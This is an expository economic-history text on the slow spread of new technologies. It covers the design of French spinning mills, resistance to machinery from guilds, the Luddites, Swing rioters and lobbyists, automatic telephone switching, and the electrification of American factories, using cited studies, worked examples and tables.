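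The buildings show this experimentation. Among 58 French mills with known dimensions and opening dates, those built before 1820 had up to seven floors and ranged from long and narrow to square. Most later mills had about three floors and were roughly twice as long as wide. Mills close to these proportions were also more likely to survive. The sample probably contains too many large, successful mills, which would understate how much early designs varied.

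Knowledge seems to have spread locally. In 1806, spinning mills near a highly productive mill were more productive, but by 1840 this pattern had almost disappeared. In Toulouse, English engineers built one mill, and other local owners then hired some of those engineers.

Juhász and colleagues found the same narrowing after adjusting for region, mill size, access to markets and spindles per worker, and after excluding small workshops. But they could not observe management or workers' skill directly, and they had no productivity figures for the mills whose dimensions they knew. The evidence that owners were learning how to organise a mill is therefore strong but indirect, and some of the improvement may have come from better-trained workers.

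France could not simply copy British mills, because Britain banned the export of machinery and the emigration of skilled workers, and its own mills were still experimenting. The historian Sidney Pollard judged that British mill layouts had become standard by about 1830, some sixty years after the first spinning machines.

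## Machine-breaking, guild rules and restrictive laws, 1580s to 1970s

Britain's ban on machinery exports targeted competitors abroad. More often, people have tried to keep a new technology out of their own town or country because they expected to lose from it. Some economists think this opposition is a main reason that useful technologies spread slowly. Riots and bans are well documented, but they caused a delay only if the technology would otherwise have arrived sooner. The best way to check is to compare a similar place that had no riot or ban. In some cases the technology moved to another town, and in others the protest changed very little.

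### Who resists, and when they succeed

Mokyr (1997) argues in *The Political Economy of Technological Change* that resistance to new technology is usually rational. People can support a new product by buying it, but those who would lose from it have no way to oppose it in the market, so they try to move the decision to a guild, a court or a parliament. Skilled workers in mid-career have a strong reason to resist, because a machine can make a skill worthless after they have spent years learning it. Owners of old machines have less reason, since they can buy the new ones, as the owners of Lancashire's water-powered mills did when steam became cheaper. Mokyr expects resistance to do least damage in countries open to trade, where producers who keep to an inferior method lose business to foreign competitors.

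*Monopoly Rights* (Prescott and Parente, 1997) uses a similar idea to explain why poor countries are poor. In its model, suppliers of labour or other inputs to an existing process have a protected monopoly, which they use to keep out better methods. Ending the monopoly could roughly triple output without any extra inputs. That figure is calculated from the model, not measured after an actual reform.

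One of their examples is Indian cotton. Strikes stopped Indian mills from giving each worker more looms, while tariffs kept out foreign cloth. From 1920 to 1938, productivity in Indian textiles rose only a third as much as in Japan, according to The New York Times' *The wealth of nations depends on how open they are* (2001). Organised opposition is therefore another possible reason Indian weavers tended so few looms, besides the differences in effort and training that Clark and Bessen disagree about.

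The tariffs mattered because banning a technology does little to protect an industry if foreign firms can use that technology to undersell it. *For Sale* (Bridgman, Livshits and MacGee, 2004) builds this into a model in which workers skilled in an old technology pay politicians to ban a new one. The workers can make one another contribute by shutting anyone who refuses out of their trade. People who would gain from the new technology have no such power over one another, so they raise no money. The model also predicts that small improvements are easier to block than large ones, because blocking them costs the country less.

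Acemoglu and Robinson (2000), in *Political Losers as a Barrier to Economic Development*, raise an objection to all of this. A group powerful enough to block a technology could probably let it in and tax the profits. Acemoglu and Robinson therefore expect rulers to block a technology when it threatens their hold on power. People who lose only money usually fail, because they lack the power to stop it. In their model, a ruler who also owns the existing monopoly blocks a rival's better technology if

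(q − s) × T + M − s × R > C

Here q is the ruler's chance of staying in power after blocking the technology, and s is the chance after admitting it. T is the other income from ruling, M the monopoly's profit, R the tax the ruler could collect from the rival, and C the cost of blocking. Suppose T is 100, M is 10, R is 15 and C is 2. If the ruler is certain to stay in power either way, the left side is −5 and the ruler admits the technology. If admitting it cuts the chance of staying in power from 90% to 70%, the left side is 19.5 and the ruler blocks it.

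Acemoglu and Robinson's main evidence is railways. In 1850 Germany had 5,856 km of track, the Habsburg Empire 1,357 km and Russia 501 km. Landowners in Britain and Germany expected to keep their political power and did not try to stop industry. The rulers of Russia and Austria feared that railways would bring revolution, and Russia changed course only after its defeat in the Crimean War. Acemoglu and Robinson call their explanation of these differences speculative. Russia was also poor and thinly populated, which would have slowed railway building under any government.

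Calestous Juma, a Kenyan scholar of science policy, gave more weight to perception in *Innovation and Its Enemies* (2016). He argued that people resist loss more than novelty, and that they may fear losing their identity or way of life as well as their income. On this view, opposition should be strongest when people expect a few to gain while many bear the risks, and it should fade as more people share in the benefits. His account covers a wider range of cases than the economists' models, but it is harder to test because almost any opponent can be said to fear some loss.

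### Guilds and the ribbon loom

Guilds, the associations that controlled urban crafts in much of Europe, could hold back new methods through what Mokyr lists as rules on prices, procedures and participation. Fixed prices stopped inventors from underselling competitors. Rules on procedure set out exactly how to make a product, and long apprenticeships kept out people with new ideas. But guilds also trained workers and passed on technical knowledge, so their overall effect on technology was not always negative.

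The ribbon loom, which wove several ribbons at once, is the best-known case. An inventor built one in Danzig (now Gdańsk) in 1579, or in the 1580s by other accounts, and the city council reportedly had him secretly drowned. The loom reappeared in the Netherlands 25 years later, according to the blog Wiser Today (2011). Dutch authorities restricted it from the 1620s, then allowed it with conditions in 1661. Imperial edicts banned it throughout Germany in 1685 and again in 1719, and Saxony did not openly permit it until 1765.

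Saxony was thus about a century behind the Netherlands in law. The real delay was probably shorter, because imperial edicts were enforced unevenly. Europe as a whole lost much less time, because the German bans moved much of the work to places that allowed the machine. Basel merchants brought the loom from the Netherlands around 1670, and ribbon-making became one of the city's main industries.

British opponents of new machines had less help from the law. Weavers harassed John Kay, who invented the flying shuttle in 1733, and he eventually settled in France, but British weavers adopted the shuttle anyway. Mokyr and Nye credit Parliament with weakening the local privileges that protected established trades. On the Continent, guilds could still take an inventor to court in 1855, when Vienna's cabinetmakers unsuccessfully sued Michael Thonet over a new way of making bentwood furniture.

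### The Luddites

The Luddites broke machines in the English Midlands and North between 1811 and 1816. The knitters who started the movement in Nottinghamshire attacked stocking frames, which had been invented more than two centuries earlier, because employers were using them to make cheap goods with untrained labour. In Yorkshire, skilled cloth finishers attacked shearing frames that mechanised their work. Crowds in Lancashire attacked mills that used power looms.

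The government sent about 12,000 soldiers against the Luddites, and in 1812 Parliament made frame-breaking punishable by death. Authorities in York hanged 17 men in January 1813. The Luddites fit Acemoglu and Robinson's category of people who lost income but had no political power.

The Luddites' attacks seem to have caused little delay. Between 1806 and 1817, the number of gig mills in Yorkshire, which raised the nap on woollen cloth, rose from 5 to 72, and the number of machine-driven shears rose from 100 to 1,462, according to E. P. Thompson's *The Making of the English Working Class* (1963). Britain had about 2,400 power looms in 1813 and 14,000 in 1820. Given this growth, a delay of a year or two is possible, but a long one is unlikely. After an 1816 attack destroyed more than 50 machines at his lace factory in Loughborough, John Heathcoat moved production to Devon, where he was already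 preparing a mill.

Earlier protests had worked better. Cloth finishers in Wiltshire largely kept out gig mills until about 1800, although manufacturers in neighbouring Gloucestershire had used them for decades. Unlike the Yorkshire Luddites, who were trying to remove machines their employers had already bought, the Wiltshire workers were defending a local custom before the machines arrived.

### Threshing machines and the Swing riots

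Farm labourers had more success than the Luddites. Threshing, which separates grain from its husks, provided up to half of farm labourers' winter income. Andrew Meikle invented a threshing machine in 1786. Early models were expensive and unreliable, but the machine spread faster after 1810. A horse-powered one raised output per worker about fivefold. Riots began in Kent in August 1830 and spread to 45 counties, and threatening letters appeared, signed by a fictitious "Captain Swing". By the end of the year, rioters had attacked 514 threshing machines. The army restored order, and courts passed 252 death sentences, most of which the government commuted.

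The harvest had been poor, and many labourers had already lost access to common land. To test whether the machines also contributed to the riots, Caprettini and Voth (2020), in *Rage against the Machines*, searched 60 regional newspapers for advertisements that mentioned threshing machines and added machines recorded in farming surveys. They then compared the machines' locations with those of riots across 9,674 parishes. Riots broke out in 26.1% of parishes with a recorded machine and 13.6% of those without.

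This comparison could mislead, since farmers may have avoided machines where they expected trouble. Caprettini and Voth therefore compared parishes by soil type. Early machines were profitable only for wheat, and English farmers grew less wheat on heavy clay. Parishes with more clay had fewer machines and, in 1830–32, fewer riots. Before 1830, clay had no clear relationship with unrest, which makes it more likely that the machines explain the difference in riots.

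By this method, each recorded machine led to about 6.5 additional riots, compared with less than 0.4 in the simple comparison. The larger figure is hard to take literally because the average parish had only 0.3 riots. Much of the problem is that the sources missed most machines. Rioters attacked threshing machines in 320 parishes, but only 36 of those parishes had a newspaper advertisement for one. If each recorded machine stands for about nine real ones, the effect is closer to 0.7 riots per machine. The size of the effect is therefore less certain than the finding that machines caused unrest.

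Other jobs seem to have reduced the anger. In parishes closer to manufacturing towns, the link between machines and riots was only a third as strong.

How long the riots delayed mechanical threshing is less certain. A 2017 draft of *Rage Against the Machines* reports in its abstract that adoption and patenting slowed for decades in the affected areas, but the published article does not include this result. The historians Eric Hobsbawm and George Rudé judged in *Captain Swing* (1969) that threshing machines did not return on the old scale, and that the labourers were the most effective machine-breakers of the century. Farmers in Scotland and northern England, where there was little rioting, kept using the machines, but wages were higher there, so a machine saved more money. A southern farmer who dismissed his threshers might also have to help support them through local taxes. The riots may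 have delayed mechanical threshing in southern England by ten or twenty years, but cheap labour would have caused some of that delay anyway.

### Road locomotives and margarine

Britain's Locomotive Acts look like a case of law holding back a technology. The 1865 Act limited self-propelled road vehicles to 4 miles an hour in the country and 2 in towns. It also required a crew of three, one of whom walked 60 yards ahead with a red flag. Parliament relaxed the flag rule in 1878. In 1896 it exempted light vehicles from most of the restrictions and raised their speed limit to 14 miles an hour.

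For most of those 31 years, no practical car existed for the law to hold back. The law mainly affected heavy steam engines, which damaged roads and frightened horses, and British firms still built and exported many of them. Two French firms, Panhard et Levassor and Peugeot, were selling petrol cars by 1891. Britain's Daimler company began production in about 1897, so the law delayed the British car industry by six years at most. The United States had no such national law, yet the Duryea company built its first batch of cars only in 1896. Some of Britain's lag behind France therefore probably had other causes.

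American dairy farmers delayed margarine for much longer. A French chemist invented it in 1869 as a cheap substitute for butter. In 1886 Congress taxed it at 2 cents a pound and made manufacturers and shops buy licences. From 1902 the tax was 10 cents a pound on margarine dyed yellow and a quarter of a cent on undyed margarine, and many states banned yellow margarine. Congress repealed the federal taxes in 1950.

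Most Americans could still buy white margarine, often with a packet of dye to mix in at home. The laws therefore reduced how much margarine people ate more than they delayed when people started eating it. Americans ate more butter than margarine until the late 1950s, while Danes were eating more margarine than butter by the 1920s. That suggests a delay of about thirty years, but Denmark is an imperfect comparison because its farmers exported most of their butter and so had less reason to fight margarine at home.

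Margarine fits the lobbying model of Bridgman and colleagues well, because organised dairy farmers faced unorganised shoppers. The political balance changed when American manufacturers began to make margarine mainly from cottonseed and soybean oil, which gave cotton and soybean farmers a reason to support it.

The margarine laws did address a real problem, because some shops were selling margarine as butter, but clear labels could have dealt with this without a tax. Boiler rules are a better example of useful regulation. In 1905 a boiler explosion at a shoe factory in Brockton, Massachusetts, killed 58 people. The state issued detailed boiler rules two years later, and the American Society of Mechanical Engineers followed with a model code that other states adopted. Manufacturers could then build to one standard for many states, and buyers had less reason to fear an explosion. The rules may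 have helped steam power spread, though most large factories already used it.

Mokyr gives an example where more resistance to change might have helped. After the First World War, American aircraft makers changed their designs so often that they probably delayed a cheap, mass-produced standard plane.

### The telephone switchboard

In the early telephone system, an operator connected each call by plugging a wire into a switchboard. Almon Strowger, an undertaker in Kansas City, invented an automatic switch in 1889, and an exchange in La Porte, Indiana, began using it in 1892. AT&T, which ran most of the American telephone network, installed its first dial telephones in 1919 and replaced its last manual exchange in 1978.

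Opposition from the operators explains little of the delay. They were mostly young women with little power over the company. AT&T wanted to replace them because they made up more than half its workforce and it was struggling to hire enough. Unions did argue against dial service at congressional hearings around 1940, but by then 60% of the Bell System had converted. *Organizational and Economic Obstacles to Automation* (Feigenbaum and Gross, 2021) traces the delay mainly to the way AT&T had built its business around operators, and then to the small size of many local exchanges.

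The early equipment was also not good enough. In trials in the early 1900s, AT&T found no real savings over manual service, and automatic switches took about another decade to match operators' speed and accuracy. In 1917 AT&T began recommending the switches for large cities, where it expected to need 70 to 80% fewer operators.

Besides connecting calls, operators timed them for billing, helped people find numbers and dealt with faults. Automatic service needed new telephones, directories and billing methods, and sometimes new buildings. Callers in big cities had always asked for an exchange by name, followed by four digits, which they could not do with a numbered dial. AT&T solved this by printing letters beside the numbers, so that callers could dial the start of the exchange's name. The lack of this idea was an informational cause of delay, and the idea cost little to apply once someone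 had thought of it.

Feigenbaum and Gross use a model to show why a firm might reject a machine that works. Each activity, such as billing, depends on a shared task, in this case switching. The cost of an activity is

1 − ½α × (number of the two tasks automated) − β (if both use the same method)

where α is the saving from automating both tasks and β is the benefit of having them work in the same way. Suppose α is 0.20 and β is 0.15. With everything manual, the cost is 0.85. Automating only the switchboard raises it to 0.90, because the new switch no longer fits the old billing system. Automating both lowers it to 0.65, but the firm has to pay for changes throughout the business. Switching alone does not pay whenever β is more than half of α.

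By 1904 independent telephone companies already had automatic exchanges in Chicago, Dayton, Grand Rapids and elsewhere, and AT&T's engineers went to study them. AT&T's existing system therefore delayed its adoption of automatic exchanges by perhaps 15 years at most, and the company spent part of that time developing switches that could handle cities with many exchanges.

The remaining six decades had more to do with market size. By 1940, 98% of the 50 largest cities in the data had at least some automatic service, compared with 31% of those ranked 101st to 500th and 7% of smaller ones. Manual switching became harder as networks grew. A thousand subscribers can form about 500,000 pairs, and ten thousand can form about 50 million. Feigenbaum and Gross assume the cost of manual service rises with the number of pairs. This probably overstates the advantage of automation in big cities, since operators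 handled only the calls people made. Small exchanges still had much less to gain and waited until equipment improved or their towns grew. The last exchange to convert served Santa Catalina Island in California, which had about 2,000 residents.

AT&T's monopoly may also have slowed the automation of telephone exchanges. Regulators limited its return on capital, but this gave it a reason to buy equipment, because it could use the expense to justify higher prices. Britain automated its exchanges between 1912 and 1976 and Australia between 1912 and 1991, both under state-owned postal services, so private ownership was not the problem. None of the three systems faced much competition, so these comparisons can't show whether competition would have made the change faster.

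## Electric motors in American factories, 1880s to 1929

American factory owners had organised their businesses around steam engines, much as AT&T had organised its business around operators. Electric motors probably first drove factory machines in 1883, a year after Thomas Edison began selling electricity. In 1899 motors still made up less than 5% of the power capacity that drove machinery in American factories, and their share took another thirty years to reach 78%. Factory productivity rose sharply only in the last ten of those years. Economic historians usually explain the wait by saying that owners had to rebuild their factories before they could benefit much from electricity.

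### The shaft-and-belt factory

A steam-powered factory usually had one engine for the whole building. *From Shafts to Wires* (Devine, 1983) describes how its power reached the machines. The engine turned a *line shaft*, an iron or steel rod about 3 inches thick that hung from the ceiling and ran the length of the floor. Leather belts connected the line shaft to shorter *countershafts*, and more belts ran from these down to the machines. To start a machine, a worker pulled a lever that moved its belt from a free-spinning pulley to one that turned the machine. In large plants, belts also passed through holes in the ceiling to drive the shafts on the floor above.

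The shafts that carried the engine's power to the machines turned all day, even when few machines were in use. By various estimates, turning them took between a third and three-quarters of that power. A broken shaft could stop a whole room, and a broken engine could stop the factory. Workers had to tighten stretched belts and fill the oilers that dripped onto the shafts. A large plant had thousands of these oilers. Fire could spread through the holes cut for the belts.

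Machines also had to stand in rows parallel to the line shaft, whether or not that suited the order of the work, so materials often had to double back across the floor.

### From one motor to one for every machine

At first, owners replaced the steam engine with a motor and kept the shafts and belts. Small factories had the most to gain. A steam engine of 5 to 10 horsepower burned 7 to 10 pounds of coal per horsepower-hour, while one of 500 to 1,000 horsepower could run on 1.5, according to Devine's longer report, *An Historical Perspective on the Value of Electricity in American Manufacturing* (1982). In 1891 the engineer Louis Bell estimated that 5 horsepower of electricity cost no more than the wages of the man who tended a small engine. Large mills used motors this way mainly to get power from a distant river. At a textile mill in Taftville, Connecticut, a single motor in the basement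 drove 1,200 looms with electricity from a dam upstream.

Under *group drive*, each group of machines had its own motor and a short line shaft. The engineer H. C. Spaulding urged manufacturers to adopt it in 1891. At about that time General Electric's works in Schenectady, New York, had 43 motors, each turning about 120 feet of shafting on average. A department could shut down while the rest of the plant kept working, and shafts could point in any direction. In 1897 the Keating Wheel Company built a factory in Connecticut with six wings at right angles to the main building, a layout that would have been very awkward to run from one central shaft.

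*Unit drive* gave each machine its own motor and did away with the shafts. The US Government Printing Office was running presses this way by 1899. In a test with 13 presses, unit drive used 12% less electricity per impression than group drive. When only five of the presses were running, it used over 40% less, because no power went into turning shafts for idle machines.

The table, calculated from Devine's figures, covers power for driving machinery in American manufacturing.

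| Year | Motors' share of capacity | Motors, million horsepower | Steam engines driving machines directly, million horsepower | Share of motor capacity using purchased electricity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1889 | 0.3% | 0.02 | 4.6 | – |
| 1899 | 5% | 0.5 | 8.0 | 37% |
| 1909 | 25% | 4.6 | 12.0 | 36% |
| 1919 | 53% | 15.6 | 11.5 | 57% |
| 1929 | 78% | 33.8 | 6.9 | 64% |

Owners added motors long before they scrapped their steam engines. Motor capacity more than tripled between 1909 and 1919, but the capacity of steam engines driving machines directly fell by only 4%. It fell by 40% in the next decade.

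### Why engineers resisted unit drive

In the 1890s most engineers recommended separate motors only for the largest machines, because giving each machine its own motor (unit drive) required far more motor capacity than having machines share one (group drive). A machine's own motor has to meet that machine's peak demand. A shared motor has to meet only the group's average demand plus a margin, since the machines rarely all need full power at once. Suppose ten machines each need up to 5 horsepower but average 0.8 over the day. One 10-horsepower motor could drive them all, but separate motors would need a total capacity of 50 horsepower. In practice, unit drive often needed five to seven times as much capacity as group drive, and small motors cost more per horsepower than large ones. Unit drive saved money on shafts and on the heavy roofs that supported them, but equipping a plant for it usually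 still cost somewhat more.

The available machines did not suit unit drive either. Manufacturers had designed them for belts, and in 1901 most machine tools had no means of connecting directly to a motor. By 1904 several of the largest lathe makers had adapted 30% of their models. That year the engineer F. B. Duncan argued that machine tools needed a complete redesign around the motor, but a 1928 textbook still described building the motor into the machine as a trend.

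Choosing a motor was also difficult. Direct-current motors could easily run at different speeds, but they were expensive and gave off sparks. Alternating-current motors were cheaper, lighter and simpler, but their speed was hard to vary, a serious drawback for a machine that did many different jobs. This drawback mattered less as factories bought more specialised machines, each of which could run at nearly the same speed all day.

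Engineers had known about unit drive since at least 1891 and had good reasons not to use it everywhere. In 1926, F. H. Penney of General Electric was still defending group drive for many uses. He thought most new installations had unit drive, but that it was hard to say which method was better without knowing a factory's operating conditions.

### Where the gain lay

Salesmen first promised factory owners lower coal bills. One maker of safes estimated that its new plant with group drive used 20 to 25% less coal. Devine calls a saving of this size typical, though the estimate comes from that one firm. But fuel was only about 0.5 to 3% of the cost of production. If it was 2%, a 25% saving would cut total cost by 0.5%. The whole cost of driving machinery, including equipment and upkeep, was probably about 5% of total cost, so even free power would have saved only that much.

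Raising output was worth much more than saving fuel. In 1901 F. B. Crocker, a professor at Columbia University, reported that electric drive often raised a factory's output by 20 to 30% with the same floor space, machinery and number of workers. Suppose a factory makes 1,000 chairs a week, spending $500 on materials and $500 on everything else, so each chair costs $1. If output rises by 25%, materials cost $625 and the other costs stay the same. The factory now makes 1,250 chairs for $1,125, or 90 cents each. This 10% saving is twenty times the saving from fuel.

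Much of the extra output came from moving materials more easily. With unit drive, owners could arrange machines in the order of the work. Overhead cranes could travel where shafts had been, and workers could take portable power tools to a large workpiece. Motors also ran at a steadier speed than belts, which slipped, and factories became cleaner and brighter. The Government Printing Office fitted forty more presses into the same building. A survey in Jerome's *Mechanization in Industry* (1934) lists 757 labour-saving changes since 1920 across several hundred manufacturing and other industrial operations. Of these, 282 were in materials handling, though not all of those needed electricity.

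Crocker's figure is probably too high for a typical factory. It summarised manufacturers' reports at engineers' meetings, where those with good results were more likely to speak. It also covered electric drive in general, and Crocker had co-founded a company that made electric motors. The Government Printing Office reported a gain of 15%. But a rise in output much smaller than 25% would still have mattered more than fuel. In the chair factory, a 5% rise would cut the cost of a chair by 2.4%, almost five times the fuel saving.

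### Old plants and expensive power

If electric drive could raise output this much in 1901, why did most factories wait so long to adopt it? The best-known explanation comes from a 1990 article by the economic historian Paul David, which compared the dynamo, or electric generator, with the computer. He argued that owners had already paid for factories built for shafts and belts, and that replacing them was unprofitable while they still worked. Unit drive therefore mainly suited people who needed a new factory anyway.

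Electricity also had to become cheap. In 1909, 64% of the motor capacity in factories ran on electricity that the factories generated themselves. Alternating current then allowed utilities to send power over longer distances, and steam turbines made large power stations cheaper to build. After about 1914, utilities had more generating capacity than all other industrial establishments combined. According to *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity* (David and Wright, 1999), utilities had also largely moved from town to state regulation, which made it easier for them to raise money and build regional networks. The real price of their electricity fell substantially from 1914–17 onwards.

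Cheap power helped small firms most, since many could not afford a power plant and had rented floor space along with power from a shaft. Some utilities also taught customers how to use motors. In 1905 Detroit Edison began lending motors to manufacturers and doing the engineering work for free.

In the 1920s investment conditions were good, and firms built new plants around unit drive. Many were single-storey, with machines arranged so that materials moved through in a line. The buildings could be lighter because they no longer had to support shafts.

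Old factories cannot explain the whole delay, however. According to figures that Devine reproduces, American manufacturers had more than three times as much capital in 1919 as in 1899. More than two-thirds of the 1919 capital was therefore less than twenty years old, acquired when electric motors were already on sale. Many owners must have chosen steam or group drive for new plants. This resembles the recurring lock-in of American flour mills. Expensive electricity, costly small motors and machines designed for belts were probably as important as old buildings.

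### The surge of the 1920s

David and Wright found that total factor productivity (TFP) in American manufacturing grew by less than 1% a year for about three decades, then by more than 5% a year from 1919 to 1929. Estimating TFP as A in the formula Y = A × K^0.3 × L^0.7 gives similar results, using the economist John Kendrick's estimates of output (Y), capital (K) and hours (L).

| Decade | Output | Hours worked | Capital | TFP, % a year |
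|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1889–99 | +50% | +30% | +66% | 0.7 |
| 1899–1909 | +58% | +39% | +86% | 0.4 |
| 1909–19 | +41% | +25% | +71% | 0.2 |
| 1919–29 | +64% | −5% | +8% | 5.2 |

Between 1919 and 1929, factories increased output by 64% with fewer hours of work and little extra capital. In each of the earlier decades, capital had grown faster than output. David and Wright found the same break in annual figures, which matters because 1919 is a doubtful starting point, so soon after the First World War. The trend growth of labour productivity rose from 1.5% a year in 1899–1914 to 5.1% in 1919–29.

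The surge was also broad. Productivity growth accelerated in 13 of 14 industry groups, and the exception, transport equipment, had already done exceptionally well in the previous decade. David and Wright infer that the main causes affected manufacturing as a whole, since a few lucky inventions in separate industries would have produced a more uneven pattern.

Electrification could explain why factories needed so little extra capital. It eliminated heavy shafts, allowed lighter buildings and let the same machines process more material. Capital per unit of output fell in 15 of 17 industry groups in the 1920s, after rising in all 17 in 1899–1909. The improvement was generally larger in industries that electrified more of their power. In *Early Twentieth Century Productivity Growth Dynamics*, David and Wright identify this change as the immediate source of the surge in productivity.

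But they also give weight to changes in the labour market. More than a million immigrants a year had arrived from Europe in the decade before 1914. The war stopped most of this immigration, and Congress restricted it in the early 1920s. After 1920, industrial workers' hourly wages, relative to general prices, were 50 to 70% higher than a decade earlier. Workers changed jobs less often, and employers became more selective in hiring. Reliable, long-serving workers were especially valuable in an electrified plant, where a disruption could be costly. Unit drive also gave workers more scope to specialise and use their own judgement.

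Output per worker and output per unit of capital tended to rise together across industries. If higher wages had merely led employers to replace workers with machines, without any improvement in organisation, output per unit of capital should have fallen in the industries where output per worker rose most. David and Wright therefore attribute the surge to electrification and the new labour market acting together. Because the two came at the same time, it is hard to tell how much each contributed.

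Management and factory methods were changing too. Ford's assembly line was in full operation at its Highland Park plant in Michigan shortly before the First World War, and the company openly explained its methods to other manufacturers. Over five years in the early 1920s, Ford cut the time from iron ore to finished car from 14 days to 3.4. David and Wright treat the assembly line as contributing to electrification, since wires suited it better than shafts. But Highland Park used group drive as well as unit drive, so an assembly line did not require a motor on every machine.

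### What David's explanation assumes

Dating the spread of unit drive to the 1920s is an inference, because nobody collected full data on how factories drove their machines. Devine relies on engineers' debates, the design of machines, the growth of utilities and the size of motors. The evidence from motor size is weak, since the average motor running on purchased electricity shrank only from 9.3 to 8.2 horsepower between 1919 and 1929. Power capacity per unit of capital is better evidence. It rose by 36% over that decade, after barely changing for thirty years, as one would expect if factories were buying the extra motor capacity that unit drive needed. Because unit drive needed this extra capacity, a factory could raise motors' share of total capacity just by switching from group drive, so the rise in that share overstates how many more machines had gone electric.

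David's explanation also assumes that motors did little for productivity until owners reorganised their factories. This is hard to reconcile with the gains that Crocker reported in 1901, which factories made with the same floor space and machinery. Motors' share of capacity rose from 5% to 53% between 1899 and 1919. If electrifying a factory raised its productivity by 25%, the spread of motors alone should have raised manufacturing TFP by roughly 12%. TFP rose by about 7% from all causes, according to the estimates in the table above. Either Crocker's factories were unusual or something else was holding productivity down.

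Records of individual plants can help test David's explanation. If he is right, factories that adopted electricity before the 1920s should have gained little at first, and new plants should have gained more than old ones that only installed motors. Places with few steam engines or water wheels to replace should also have electrified sooner. If factories that kept their old buildings made large gains soon after adoption, that would suggest electricity benefited its users quickly and was only slow to spread.

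## Newer evidence on whether electrification paid off slowly

In 1900 most American factories could not buy cheap electricity. National productivity may therefore have risen slowly because electric motors took time to make factories more productive, or only because few factories had them. Places near early hydropower stations help distinguish these explanations, because those stations produced electricity much more cheaply than coal-fired ones.

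### Factories near hydropower

Fiszbein, Lafortune and colleagues compared productivity near and far from these stations between 1890 and 1940 in *Powering Up Productivity*, a 2020 working paper revised in 2024. Because the census's records of individual factories for this period have not survived, they used its published totals for each industry in each large city, which gave them about 17,000 observations on 142 industries in 134 areas.

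A simple comparison of places would be misleading, since a river that suits a power station may also help trade. Fiszbein and colleagues therefore compared industries within each place. In 1890, before motors spread, flour mills, paper mills and ironworks used a lot of power per dollar of output, while makers of clothing and artificial flowers used little. Cheap electricity should have helped a flour mill more than a clothing factory. The estimate is

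effect = (flour − clothing, near a station) − (flour − clothing, far from one)

Suppose output per worker near a station rises by 30% in flour and 20% in clothing, while elsewhere it rises by 20% in both. The effect is 10 percentage points. Anything that helps all the factories in one place equally cancels out, and so does any national trend in flour or clothing.

A county counts as near if its centre was within 70 km of a large hydropower station in 1912. According to this comparison, by 1900 cheap power had raised productivity by 4% more in an industry at the 75th percentile of energy intensity than in one at the 25th. The difference was 10 or 11% by 1920 and stayed near that level until 1940. There was no such difference in 1880, before the stations existed.

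Factories also changed how they worked. By 1910, power-intensive industries near hydropower had more capital per worker, a smaller share of craftsmen and a wider range of occupations. Fiszbein and colleagues infer that factories could reorganise quickly once power was cheap, but data on occupations do not show where machines stood or whether each had its own motor. One cotton mill in Columbia, South Carolina, began running on electric motors in 1894 because the riverbank was too steep for the water to drive its machines directly. General Electric designed motors for the mill that were reportedly at least six times as powerful as any it had built before.

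### Why the national figures show a long lag

When Fiszbein and colleagues ignored location and compared 156 industries nationwide, they found the familiar long lag, with power-intensive industries showing no sign of an advantage until 1930. A national figure for flour milling, for example, averages the mills that had cheap power with the many that did not, so a large local gain becomes small and hard to detect.

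The table shows the extra growth in output per worker since 1890, in per cent, in an industry that used 2.7 times as much power per unit of output as another. The first three columns of estimates compare places with and without hydropower. Asterisks mark estimates that are statistically significant at the 5% level.

| Year | Near a 1912 station | Same, adjusted for productivity in 1890 | County had a station in 1900 | Whole country, ignoring location |
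|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1900 | 4.7* | 2.5 | 0.2 | 1.7 |
| 1910 | 6.2* | 4.0 | 4.5 | 1.7 |
| 1920 | 10.0* | 6.7* | 6.6* | 2.0 |
| 1930 | 8.0* | 6.1* | 6.2* | 3.5 |
| 1940 | 8.6* | 4.7* | 6.7* | 0.9 |

The evidence for a gain by 1900 is weak. The estimated gain roughly halves after adjusting for productivity in 1890, and it disappears when the comparison uses stations that already existed in 1900. The census identified only 44 such stations, so many places near a station in 1912 probably had none nearby in 1900. Fiszbein and colleagues consider the 1900 list less reliable, and it leaves out factories that bought power from a neighbouring county. The evidence for a gain by 1920 is stronger because the gain appears in all three local comparisons, and it still came before most of the national surge.

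The national comparison is also weak evidence, because its estimate for 1920 has a margin of error of about 4 percentage points either way and so cannot rule out an average gain of 5%.

The estimated size of the local gain is less plausible than the gain itself. The estimates for 1920 imply that 1% more electric horsepower per unit of output raised labour productivity by 1.5%. At that rate, doubling electric power would nearly triple output per worker, yet motor capacity in American factories grew about thirtyfold between 1899 and 1919 without a comparable rise in productivity. The estimate may be too high because hydropower helped power-intensive industries in other ways, or because the data understate how much more electricity they used.

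Productivity had risen by 1900 where firms were large, but it showed no clear gain until 1930 where they were small, even though output and employment there rose early. Fiszbein and colleagues think competition made small firms expand, while large firms kept more of the savings from electricity as profit. If small firms also cut their prices, productivity measured in dollars would understate their gains.

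### North Carolina's cotton mills

Records of individual factories do survive in North Carolina, where the state's labour department published them. Damron (2025), in *Gains from factory electrification*, used them to follow 714 cotton mills from 1905 to 1926. Over that period the share using electricity rose from 5% to 83%.

Electrified mills produced about 13% more per worker than others, but well-run mills may have been quicker to buy motors. Damron therefore compared each mill's productivity before and after it electrified, and used mills that did not switch at the same time to account for general trends. Electrification raised labour productivity by 10% and total factor productivity (TFP) by 9%. The TFP estimate accounts for the number of workers, spindles and horsepower, so extra equipment explains little of the gain. The estimate could still be too high if a new owner bought motors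 and made other improvements at the same time.

These gains came in mills that already existed, which is some evidence against the view that old factories had to be replaced before electricity paid off. But the data don't show how soon the gains came, because the reports give output only from 1912 and the 10% is an average over all the years after a mill switched.

Another of Damron's results favours David's argument. Mills that ran entirely on electricity produced about 11% more per worker than mills without it. Mills that combined electricity with steam or water produced only about 1% more, a difference that could be due to chance. Damron takes this as support for the argument that old power equipment limited the benefits. But the result comes from comparing different mills, and the all-electric ones may have been better in other ways. The reports also don't distinguish a mill with a motor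 on every machine from one with a single motor turning the old shafts.

### Who electrified

Mills that used only steam were about 8 percentage points more likely than water-powered mills to have adopted electricity by the next report. Damron attributes the difference to sunk investment in waterpower, which cost little to run once built. Larger mills also switched sooner, but more productive mills did not.

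New mills had no old equipment to replace, and after 1915 most opened with electricity. Only 19 of the 136 that opened after 1919 did without it. Three of those had bought an existing factory, and five were in towns where no other mill had electrified. The recurring lock-in of the American flour mills therefore seems to have been rare among new cotton mills by the 1920s. Older textile regions electrified more slowly. In 1929 purchased electricity supplied 77% of the power in North Carolina's cotton mills and 41% in those of Massachusetts.

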